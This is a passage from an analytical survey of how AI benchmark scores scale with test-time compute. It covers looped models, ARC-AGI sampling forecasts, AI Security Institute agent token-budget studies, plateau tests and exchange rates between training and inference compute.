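where L∞ is the lowest loss the model can reach by looping, and Z and z are positive constants. Each extra loop removes a fixed fraction of the remaining improvable loss. On a logarithmic axis, such a curve flattens much more abruptly than the power laws for repeated sampling.

For a 140-million-parameter model trained with an average of eight loops, the loss fell from 3.28 after one loop to 2.97 after four, but only to 2.95 after eight. If the loss follows an exponential curve through those three values, further loops would lower it by only about 0.001 in total, no matter how many are added.

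At every model size, the gains plateaued near the number of loops used in training. Prairie and colleagues found that z is inversely proportional to that number, so a model trained with more loops needs more of them to get the benefit. Training with more loops can lower L∞, but running more loops after training cannot.

This makes the flattening unusually easy to forecast. A formula combining the training and looping laws predicted the loss of 140- and 370-million-parameter models that were not used to fit it, with average errors of 0.85% to 1.31%. Prairie and colleagues have not tested the formula on large models.

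## The ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of log-linear forecasts

The AI researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI puzzles to test whether a system can solve problems unlike those it has seen. In 2024, when language models still failed most of the first set, people fitted straight lines to their scores and calculated how much sampling it would take to beat the benchmark. Models have since solved nearly all of that set, so we can compare those calculations with what happened.

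Each puzzle shows a few (usually three) pairs of grids made of coloured cells. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

A system that writes the rule as a program can run the program on the example pairs and discard it if any output is wrong. It can't check the output for the new grid, because only the grader has that answer. Suppose the largest shape in every example is red. A program that moves the red shape and one that moves the largest shape will both pass, but they may produce different outputs for the new grid. The examples are therefore a verifier that can accept wrong answers, like the public tests in a programming contest.

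### Greenblatt's line

In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt tried 100 puzzles from the public evaluation set with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without o1's training in long reasoning. His post, *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), describes the method:

1. A prompt of about 30,000 tokens shows the model the puzzle as images and text, together with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning.
2. The model writes about 5,000 Python programs for the puzzle.
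3. The model sees what the 12 most promising programs actually output, and writes about 3,000 corrected versions.
4. The programs that reproduce all the examples vote on the new grid, and the system submits the three most common outputs.

This solved 50% of the puzzles. GPT-4o scored 9% on the full public set with a plain prompt, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

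Greenblatt measured the returns to sampling using only his best prompt, without the corrections. Accuracy was 30% with 1,024 programs and 34% with 2,048. The fitted line rose about 3 points per doubling, or 10 points per tenfold increase. He excluded budgets below eight programs because including them sometimes made the fit considerably worse at the larger budgets he cared about.

Greenblatt extended the line to estimate that this prompt alone would need 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50%. He also estimated that the full method would need about 2 million to reach 70%. The second estimate assumed that the correction step would keep fixing a fifth of the remaining failures, an assumption he called dubious. He warned that the line could not continue indefinitely because it would pass 100%.

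He also tried a fit in which the logarithm of the miss rate falls linearly, so accuracy can approach 100% but never pass it. This fit matched his data slightly less well. The table extends both curves from 37%, the value his line gives at 4,096 programs, with the same slope at that point.

| Programs per puzzle | Straight line | Straight line in the log of the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 31% | 31% |
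| 4,096 | 37% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 51% | 50% |
| 2 million | 64% | 59% |
| 268 million | 85% | 71% |

The two curves are practically the same up to 100,000 programs. But reaching 85%, the score required for the ARC Prize grand prize, takes 268 million programs on the first curve and about 3 trillion on the second. Greenblatt expected both fits to start failing in fewer than ten more doublings, and even on the first curve, 85% is 17 doublings beyond his 2,048 programs. His post therefore doesn't support extending either curve that far.

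The starting point matters almost as much. ARC Prize credits Greenblatt with 43% at 2,048 programs, nine points more than his post reports for that number. It may have meant a later leaderboard submission, for which he planned to use fewer programs than in his own tests. From 43%, a slope of 3 points per doubling reaches 85% after 14 doublings, at about 34 million programs. Starting from 34% takes three more doublings, or eight times as many programs. ARC Prize wrote that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle, which falls between these two estimates, but it gave no calculation. Greenblatt's scores also had a standard error of about 5 points because they came from only 100 puzzles.

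Greenblatt gained far more by improving his method than he could have by sampling more programs. He estimated that his first prompt, without corrections, would have needed 1.5 million programs to reach 50%. After about six days of work, his final method reached 50% with about 8,000.

### The claim that a verifier makes accuracy logarithmic

When OpenAI released its first o1 models in September 2024, ARC Prize drew a general rule from the o1 chart and Greenblatt's curve. It wrote that as long as an external verifier contains the answer, "you will see accuracy scale up logarithmically with compute". It said the only conceptual limit was whether the problem is decidable.

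Accuracy cannot keep rising log-linearly with compute, because a logarithm grows without bound and accuracy stops at 100%. A log-linear curve could still describe the range below that well. But a perfect verifier only makes accuracy equal to coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, and coverage need not rise log-linearly. For the Pythia models on CodeContests, coverage stayed at zero.

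ARC Prize noted that brute-force search without any AI could solve at least half of the ARC-AGI puzzles. But a search that combines a fixed list of grid operations will never find a rule that those operations can't express, even if it can check each candidate rule perfectly.

Neither of ARC Prize's two examples meets the condition ARC Prize itself set. Greenblatt could check his programs only against the worked examples, and OpenAI's chart showed o1's accuracy on single attempts. ARC Prize called the two relationships "identical", but it could compare only their shapes because o1's compute axis had no numbers.

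ARC Prize's current *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each reasoning model at several effort levels, and ARC Prize says these curves typically show "asymptotic behavior as thinking time increases". This doesn't contradict the 2024 claim, because the models on the leaderboard have no verifier that contains the answer. But it means the claim is the wrong guide for extrapolating a reasoning model's scores.

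### The o3 preview at two budgets

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 with 6 samples per puzzle and again with 1,024, which took about 172 times the compute. It used 400 public puzzles and 100 "semi-private" ones, which it does not publish. These are the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024):

| Puzzles | Samples | Score | Total tokens | Listed cost per puzzle |
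|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| Semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| Public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $167 |
| Public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

A 172-fold increase is 2.24 tenfold steps, so the score rose by about 5 points per tenfold increase on the semi-private puzzles and 4 on the public ones. The public figure would be higher if measured by tokens, which rose only 86-fold there. The listed costs would give a slope of 8 points per tenfold increase in spending, about twice the true one, because the $167 appears to use an older price. At the $80 per million tokens that matches the other three rows, it would be about $22.

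These slopes are about half of Greenblatt's 10 points, but at such high accuracies that is no evidence of a plateau, because an S-curve also gets flatter as it nears the top. With an exponent of about −0.12, the coverage formula of Brown and colleagues has a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in budget at 34%. With the same exponent, multiplying the budget by 172 raises accuracy from 75.7% to 86%, and from 82.8% to 90%. The measured scores were slightly higher in both cases. There is no reason why an exponent for GPT-4o's programs should apply to o3, so the close match may be luck.

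The scores at the two budgets don't show how a larger budget would perform either. Another 172-fold increase would raise the semi-private score to 99% if it followed a straight line through the two points, or to 94% if it followed Brown and colleagues' formula fitted to the same points. If the curve had already levelled off, the score would stay at about 88%. A third measurement at that larger budget would distinguish between these forecasts, but it would cost around $780,000 per puzzle.

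Even the slope between the two points is uncertain. If the larger run solved every puzzle the smaller one did, plus 12 more out of 100, the 95% range for the gain is roughly 7 to 20 points. The slope could then be from 3 to 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the top of that range is close to Greenblatt's slope.

The two experiments also used different kinds of samples and different puzzle sets, which are further reasons not to put them on one curve. Each of Greenblatt's samples was a short argument and a Python program that the system could run. Each of o3's used about 56,000 tokens on the semi-private puzzles, and ARC Prize could only speculate about how the model searched for an answer. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Ord's essay for Forethought raises the same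 problem about o1 and o3, which never ran at equal cost on this benchmark. Some unknown part of the apparent jump from o1 to o3 came from the extra training and the larger budget.

With 1,024 samples, o3 still failed 34 of the public puzzles (about 9%), although ARC Prize considered them straightforward for people. The scores alone don't show whether o3 would have solved them with more samples.

### Scores and costs through 2026

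Later models solved most of the puzzles that o3 had missed. On the semi-private version of the first benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, the o3 preview failed 12.5% of the puzzles with its larger budget. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed ten entries that failed only 1.5%. The puzzles were therefore solvable, and o3 was limited by the model itself or the way it was run.

The highest score listed was 98.5%, reached by ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An ambiguous puzzle or a wrong answer key is a more likely explanation than the models' own weaknesses, which would be unlikely to stop so many different models at exactly the same score. The scores alone don't prove this.

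In 2025, ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the format of the first benchmark but has more complex puzzles (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The table compares scores and cost per puzzle on the two benchmarks. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 come from The Decoder and the rest from ARC Prize.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples (2024) | 87.5% | $4,560 | – | – |
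| o3, high effort (2025) | – | – | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | – | – | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 65.7% | $0.51 | – | – |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 68% | about $1 | about 16% | $2–4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, maximum effort (July 2026) | 89.0% | $0.02 | 61.4% | $0.04 |

Larger budgets can't explain the improvement in the last row, because DeepSeek's model scored 55 points more than o3 on ARC-AGI-2 at about a twentieth of the cost. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* also gives the model's scores at lower effort, which allow a rough split of that gain. At low effort the model scored 46.0%, about 40 points above o3 at high effort, and going from low to maximum effort added the other 15. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 84.0% at low effort and only 5 points more at maximum effort.

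The split is rough because effort labels don't match across models, and prices reflect hardware and profit margins as well as compute. "Better models" also includes any gains from training on similar puzzles. Results at a given effort setting are also noisy. For example, DeepSeek's model solved several public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at high effort that it failed at maximum effort.

In 2025, spending more on a single generation of models barely improved scores on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize found that o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more compute per answer, scored 4.9% at $7.55 per puzzle. It cost nine times as much as o3 and scored slightly lower. A forecaster who extended that flat curve would have missed nearly all of the following year's improvement.

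The top ARC-AGI-2 score in ARC Prize's *Results* rose from 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November. The table lists each model's best score without its cost, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from spending more.

In January 2025, Ord guessed that AI systems would beat the o3 preview's 88% on ARC-AGI-1 at human-level cost within six years. He took the human cost to be about $3 per puzzle, and estimated that a thousandfold fall in price would take about five years at the usual rate of fourfold a year. DeepSeek's model did it 18 months later, for two cents. His guess was correct, but the price fell far faster than he assumed. It went from $4,560 to $0.02 in 19 months, a 228,000-fold fall, when fourfold a year would have given about ninefold.

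Much of that fall in cost came from abandoning a wasteful method, in which the o3 preview used about 170 times as much compute to gain its last 12 points. Measured from the preview's six-sample run, which cost $26, the cost fell about 1,300-fold while the score rose 13 points. That is still much faster than the trend Ord used.

ARC Prize's annual competition is a better test of progress at a limited budget, because entries must run offline on restricted hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and that four teams passed 85%.

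*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top systems, which works much like Greenblatt's. Several agents write and test programs, then another model pass inspects their solutions and revises the outputs. The system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard, using a compressed open model with 176 billion parameters and running for twelve hours on four L4 graphics cards, which are modest by data-centre standards. Frieder credits a combination of design, inference and training choices, including reinforcement learning, rather than any single component. On Greenblatt's line, GPT-4o would have needed more than 268 million programs per puzzle to match that score on the easier ARC-AGI-1.

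## Agents given millions of tokens

An agent runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, sometimes for hundreds of turns. It can use what it learned from earlier attempts in later ones, so the coverage law for independent samples does not apply within a run.

*Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared independent attempts with an agent that revised its code after feedback, using Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens per task, independent attempts solved 80.0% and the revising agent solved 57.8%. With 5,000 tokens, independent attempts solved 77.8% and the revising agent solved 93.3%. The revising agent reached 97.8% with 20,000 tokens, while independent attempts levelled off well below 100%. Each task is worth 6.7 percentage points, so the gaps between the methods amount to two or three tasks. Still, someone who had tested only the smallest budget would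 have chosen the wrong method for the larger ones.

Samples are no longer a useful unit, because an agent's run has no fixed length. Researchers count tokens instead, but they don't always count the same ones. The model rereads the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation holds 112,000 tokens after 56 turns, but the model has read about 3.2 million. One study might record that run as 112,000 tokens of context and another as 3.2 million total tokens.

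To keep a long run within the model's context window, the software replaces older turns with a summary written by the model, a step called compaction. If compaction keeps the conversation at around 100,000 tokens, a budget of 10 million total tokens allows about 100 turns.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

McFadyen and colleagues made the broadest measurements at budgets of this size. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, and added the institute's earlier results on two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. The caps ranged from 5 million to 100 million total tokens per run.

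All the models in the main experiment worked in the same simple loop of actions and results. The software compacted the conversation whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but a small judge model ended the run if it found three or more consecutive answers equivalent.

Each model made five runs per task with feedback and five without. Without feedback, every submission got the same reply, "Your answer has been saved", whether it was right or wrong. With feedback, the agent learned whether its answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the agent learned how many points it had earned. The cybersecurity runs all had feedback.

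McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at each cap with the score at the budget that published evaluations usually allow. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-written questions from many academic fields. The last column shows the average gain in score per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Cap | Average gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
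| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The FrontierMath gain is about 1.4 problems out of 12. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam may be slightly overstated, because the published limit of 64,000 tokens covers only output, while the study's token counts also include input.

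Terminal-Bench seems to gain little because its usual budget is already close to the cap. Going from 7.3 million tokens to 10 million is only about a seventh of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so a gain of 1.3 points is steep. The size of the gain also depends on the choice of 7.3 million as the starting point. McFadyen and colleagues got that figure by converting the benchmark's longest time limit into tokens. Limits vary by task from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of only 15 minutes. *More compute, more capability*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the research, starts its comparison at 1 million tokens. From there to 10 million, performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 25%.

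### Which curves were still rising

Under the study's plateau rule, a curve is still rising if its slope over the last doubling of the budget is at least 1 point per tenfold increase.

| Benchmark | Models still rising at the cap |
|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | all six |
| Capture-the-flag tasks (cybersecurity) | all ten |
| The Last Ones (cybersecurity) | three of five |
| FrontierMath | mostly the newer ones |
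| Humanity's Last Exam | one of six without feedback, two with it |
| SWE-Bench Pro | three of six in each condition |
| HealthBench | none |

The SWE-Bench Pro result is close to random. Each curve contains 500 runs, so two runs that succeed in the second half of the budget are enough to classify it as rising. Opus 4.5 passed the threshold only without feedback and Opus 4.6 only with feedback, which looks more like noise than a difference between the models.

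On The Last Ones, a single long exercise scored out of 32 steps, the oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, levelled off at a low score, and the newest, Mythos Preview, levelled off at a high one.

A rising curve also has less room to rise than its slope suggests if most runs have already ended, because a larger cap can help only the runs that were still going when the tokens ran out. The next table uses the results with feedback. The forecast extends a straight line through the scores at the usual budget and at the cap.

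| Benchmark | Solved at the cap | Ran out of tokens | Highest possible score with a larger cap | Forecast at ten times the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 5.0% | 69.7% | 76.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 4.2% | 53.7% | 57.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 0.3% | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.8% | 13.2% | 79.0% | 74.6% |

Three of the four forecasts are impossible under the study's rules, because too many runs had stopped after repeating an answer. Terminal-Bench was the only benchmark where enough runs were still working for the trend to continue. These limits apply to the runs as they happened, but agents might pace themselves differently with a larger token budget, and some might eventually have tried something new without the rule against repetition.

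### Resubmission, with and without feedback

Letting agents submit again after their first answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks, including by 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, agents answered about 24% correctly on the first try. Resubmission without feedback added 9.3 points, for a final score of about 33%, and resubmission with feedback added 25.2 points, for a final score of about 50%.

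Feedback probably helped so much there because the questions have short answers and the agents had no tools. An agent that learns its answer is wrong can rule it out and try the next candidate. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, which an agent could have solved by elimination. Agents needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of the gain, compared with three on FrontierMath. Feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, where resubmission added 16.0 points with it and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, its effect on eventual success was not statistically significant.

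The curves without feedback are close to coverage curves, because a run keeps its credit for any correct submission. The submissions in a run take the place of independent samples. The agent does not learn which submission was right, so a user would still have to choose among them. The 9.3-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is thus an upper bound on what a user would gain.

The scoring rule matters more on some tasks than on others. Scoring only the first or the last submission made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents that found a correct answer kept it. A small pilot suggested that a language model could pick the right submission often enough to close much of the gap on some benchmarks.

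With feedback, the run stops at the correct answer, and the score is what a user would get if they also had an oracle verifier. That is realistic for formal proofs and some programming tasks, but not for expert questions whose answers nobody has checked.

### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also divided each budget among ten independent runs and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. The last column shows the total budget at which ten runs began to solve more tasks than a single run given the whole budget.

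| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs, same total budget | Ten runs lead from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

An agent working on a software project has to read the code and set up its tools before it can make progress, and ten short runs repeat that work ten times. Restarting takes little extra compute on questions that need no tools. The gain from splitting the tokens across runs also shrank with newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten runs than with one.

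The comparison somewhat favours splitting the budget across ten runs, because it equalises the tokens allowed rather than the tokens used. A single run that ends after repeating its answer leaves the rest of its budget unused, while ten runs can use more of theirs. Splitting also requires an oracle verifier to choose the successful run.

Part of the 28-point HealthBench gain is also probably grading noise. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and compared with two stronger judges that agreed with each other, it overrated 17% of them by more than 0.20 on a scale that runs up to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel because it underrated about as many. They would cancel in an average, but this analysis counted a task as solved if any run scored above 0.38, so one inflated grade is enough. If the errors were independent, ten answers would have an 84% chance of including at least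 one overrated by more than 0.20. The errors tend to fall on the same questions, which lowers that chance.

The grading on Humanity's Last Exam was much more reliable. GPT-4o-mini accepted one wrong answer out of 2,186 and rejected 12% of the correct ones, so the exam scores are, if anything, too low.

### What newer models do better

A newer model's curve can be higher because the model solves more tasks, solves them with fewer tokens, or succeeds more often on tasks that it could already solve. McFadyen and colleagues measured each of these separately:

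- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, which excludes most lucky successes.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs on those tasks.
- Reliability is the share of its runs on those tasks that succeed.

They then fitted a regression for each benchmark. The table gives the estimated difference between the newest and the oldest model on a task of average difficulty. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

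| Benchmark | Reach, points | Output tokens per solved task | Reliability, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | −32%* | +61 |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 | −75% | +22 |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 | −33% | +15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +7%* | +22 |
| HealthBench | +10 | −49% | +1* |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | −19% | +10 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability, which describes the mathematics and exam results well. On the capture-the-flag tasks, though, the newer models used a quarter of the tokens, which is itself a large improvement. They still used about 60% fewer on the 27 tasks that every model could solve.

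Greater efficiency shifts a curve to the left, and greater reach lets it rise higher. Newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the capture-the-flag tasks, so an older model's slope would have underestimated its successors' gains. However, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

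### Longer tasks and larger budgets

The cybersecurity scores come closest to a straight line. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and the average run at the larger limit cost around $10. Older models gained less from the extra tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers The Last Ones and a second exercise, also found log-linear growth with no plateau. The two plateaus on The Last Ones came from applying the later study's rule to an overlapping set of models.

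AISI offers an explanation for the straight lines. For 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks, it plotted the fewest tokens any agent needed against the time a skilled person would take. Tokens rose as a power of human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. At those exponents, a tenfold larger budget reaches tasks that are 10 to 27 times as long. If a benchmark has similar numbers of one-hour, ten-hour and hundred-hour tasks, each tenfold increase puts a similar number of additional tasks within reach, and the score climbs steadily until the longest tasks are solved. As with repeated sampling, the line then reflects how the benchmark's designers distributed difficulty across the tasks.

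The relation between task length and token use is too loose for precise forecasts. AISI's own examples put an hour-long task at millions of tokens and a week-long one at billions, but under the fitted exponents, the week-long task's 40 times as much work should need at most 40 times as many tokens.

The token budget also isn't the only obstacle. AISI estimates that the best models complete cybersecurity tasks about 2 hours long in 80% of attempts with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks about 14 hours long at the same success rate with 50 million. If tokens alone had limited the models, a budget 20 times larger should have increased task length at least 20-fold, but it increased only about sevenfold.

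Even so, a fixed token cap can distort estimates of progress, because it cuts off the longest tasks first, and only the newest models could have solved those. For models released over the past year, the estimated growth in task length was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with a cap of 2.5 million.

### General agents and the statistical plateau test

Li and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a benchmark that mixes search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Every agent has the tools for all of these tasks and must work out which ones it needs. The researchers define the budget as the length of the conversation, including tool results, rather than the total number of tokens read.

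Their plateau test compares each budget with the next larger one:

1. For each task, subtract the result at the smaller budget from the result at the larger one. With one run per budget, this gives −1, 0 or +1.
2. Average the differences to get the gain.
3. Resample the tasks 10,000 times to estimate the standard error of that average, and reduce it slightly because the tasks are a sample from a finite benchmark.
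4. Subtract 1.645 standard errors from the gain. If the result is above zero, the gain is significant at the 5% level.

The plateau is the budget reached by the last significant step. These are the results for Qwen3-235B on search tasks:

| Context budget | 64,000 | 80,000 | 96,000 | 112,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5.1% | 12.6% | 14.6% | 20.1% | 18.1% |

Only the last step failed the test, which puts the plateau at 112,000 tokens. That step's lower bound was −4.5 points. An upper bound calculated the same way would be about +0.5 points, which is compatible with a slope of 8 points per tenfold increase.

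The climb before the plateau also looks steep partly because the axis shows the total token budget, which includes about 42,000 tokens of descriptions for all the tools. A 64,000-token budget leaves roughly 22,000 tokens for work, and a 112,000-token budget leaves 70,000, so the agent's working space more than triples while the total budget rises by 75%.

Some of the other curves fell. DeepSeek-R1 scored 20.6% on search tasks at 64,000 tokens and 12.6% at 128,000, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 48.9% to 30.3% on tool use. Individual tasks switched between solved and unsolved as the budget grew. Li and colleagues give two reasons: a long history can lead an agent to abandon a correct answer, and each budget is tested in a fresh run that may take a different path by chance.

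They also tried having the agent summarise its progress before every turn, and having GPT-5 check its work. Neither prevented the decline, and they conclude that better strategies raise the curve without changing its shape. Their coding results for Qwen3-235B don't quite support that. Between 96,000 and 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 27.7% to 21.5% with the basic method, but only from 28.0% to 27.7% with GPT-5's checks, which delayed the decline until 144,000 tokens.

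Several differences could explain why McFadyen and colleagues found so much more growth. Their agents discarded old turns through compaction, while Li and colleagues deliberately left out methods that shrink the context. McFadyen and colleagues also let an agent keep credit for a correct answer it later abandoned, and most of their models were newer and stronger. It is hard to say which difference mattered most without an experiment that changes one at a time.

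Running the agents in parallel still required a way to select the correct answer. Qwen3-235B found a correct answer to 26.6% of the search tasks in at least one of four runs, and majority voting selected a correct answer for 23.0%. Selection with GPT-5 as the judge was correct for 11.1%, below the 15.6% for a single run.

### Plateaus made by the test rules

A turn limit can end a run before the agent has used its token budget. SWE-Bench Pro evaluations usually allow between 50 and 250 turns. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that their agents had used about 473,000 tokens by turn 50 and 16 million by turn 250. If an evaluator stops every run at 50 turns but plots the score up to 30 million tokens, the curve will flatten at around half a million tokens, even if more turns would have raised the score.

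Time limits have the same effect. In September 2025, Terminal-Bench (2025) replaced a score that would have topped its leaderboard with a footnote because the developers had changed the timeouts. Some official limits were too strict. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that the next version corrected 28 of the 89 tasks, some of which had not allowed enough resources for a valid solution to finish. After the corrections, no task remained unsolved. McFadyen and colleagues used the uncorrected version, so some failures in their data may come from faulty tasks. They lifted the overall time limit but still cut off any tool call after 180 seconds, which could block a long computation at any token budget.

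Terminal-Bench 4.0 now gives every task eight hours, and its developers report that frontier models rarely or never run out of time. They chose the limit by running the tasks with far more resources than needed, then looking for a setting that no longer affected the scores. The same check would work for turn limits and context handling.

Readers can't make this check for many published scores. Of the 61 sources McFadyen and colleagues examined, 42 gave no token limit and 47 gave no time limit.

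### Forecasts from shorter runs

Runs with tens of millions of tokens are expensive to repeat across a whole benchmark, and AISI is developing methods to predict their results from cheaper runs. The usual shortcut is to take runs made with a large token budget and count how many had already succeeded at each smaller budget. McFadyen and colleagues drew their curves this way. The shortcut assumes that an agent given 8 million tokens behaves, during its first 2 million, like an agent given only 2 million.

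METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes one such curve that was misleading. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's coding tool with a budget of 8 million tokens. The curve showed no clear plateau, which suggested that the budget was too small. METR then repeated the test with 32 million tokens, but in preliminary results the length of task the model could complete barely changed.

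One possible reason is that the agents could see how many tokens they had left. An agent that works until its tokens are nearly gone and then submits will produce a late rise at any cap, even if it would have done just as well by submitting earlier. AISI correctly says that a score on a rising curve is a lower bound, but here the bound was already close to the result at four times the budget.

Single runs are even harder to extrapolate. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) examined research agents whose best score so far rises in steps, with long flat stretches between them. Forecasters, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, saw the first 5–20% of a run and had to predict the rest. None did better than assuming that the score would stay the same, and the language models tended to predict gains that didn't happen.

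Reading several runs of the same task together helped GPT-5.6 Sol rank tasks by how much room for improvement was left. Its ranking score rose from 0.42 with two runs per task to 0.63 with eight. Early results can therefore help a developer decide which tasks to give more compute, even when the developer can't use them to predict what a particular run will achieve with it.

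## Spending more on an old model or using a newer one

If a model falls short of a target, its user can give it more test-time compute or switch to a newer model. Forecasts often treat the two as interchangeable at a fixed rate. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), for example, Ord drew on earlier work to claim that ten times the test-time compute often helps as much as 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute, but only at "the current margins". Without that limit, the same rate would imply that 1,000 times the test-time compute helps as much as 30 to 1,000 times the pretraining compute.

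### Exchange rates between training and test-time compute

Part of that earlier work is Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, which Villalobos and Atkinson wrote in 2023, before reasoning models existed. They estimated how much extra test-time compute would let a model match another that had more training:

| Kind of task | Extra test-time compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
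| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

In every row, it takes roughly 10 to 100 times more test-time compute to substitute for each tenfold increase in training compute. The rows differ much more in how far this substitution can go. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* also describes it as possible only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

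The bottom row is also the least certain. Villalobos and Atkinson based it partly on AlphaCode's coverage, and extrapolated their fitted law over twice the range of the data. They had low confidence in the result because coverage had levelled off in a similar set of mathematics results. When AlphaCode could submit only ten programs per problem, training compute could be cut by at most a factor of ten, which required about 28 times the test-time compute.

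The exchange rate between training compute and test-time compute can also change as performance improves. For programs that play the board game Hex, Villalobos and Atkinson found that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude required about 1.6 orders of magnitude more search at low skill, but only 0.7 at high skill. They found no remaining tradeoff near perfect play.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a newer estimate. Its main result is that a model trained with one order of magnitude less compute needs about 1.4 orders of magnitude more test-time compute to compensate. Ruiloba Portilla made the estimate during a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which would achieve less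 if users could make up for smaller training runs with more test-time compute.

The method was:

1. Take published test runs from Artificial Analysis, with the score and total output tokens of each, and add Epoch AI's estimates of the models' training compute.
2. Sort the runs into bands by training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide, and into eight bands by tokens.
3. Average the ten best scores in each combination of bands, and join the averages into one curve for each level of training compute.
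4. Read off how many tokens each curve needs to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond.

Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens for the whole test, while those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. The published figures therefore give a 14.4-fold difference, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, rather than the 1.4 in the headline. Ruiloba Portilla found a difference of about one order of magnitude on a test of reasoning over long documents.

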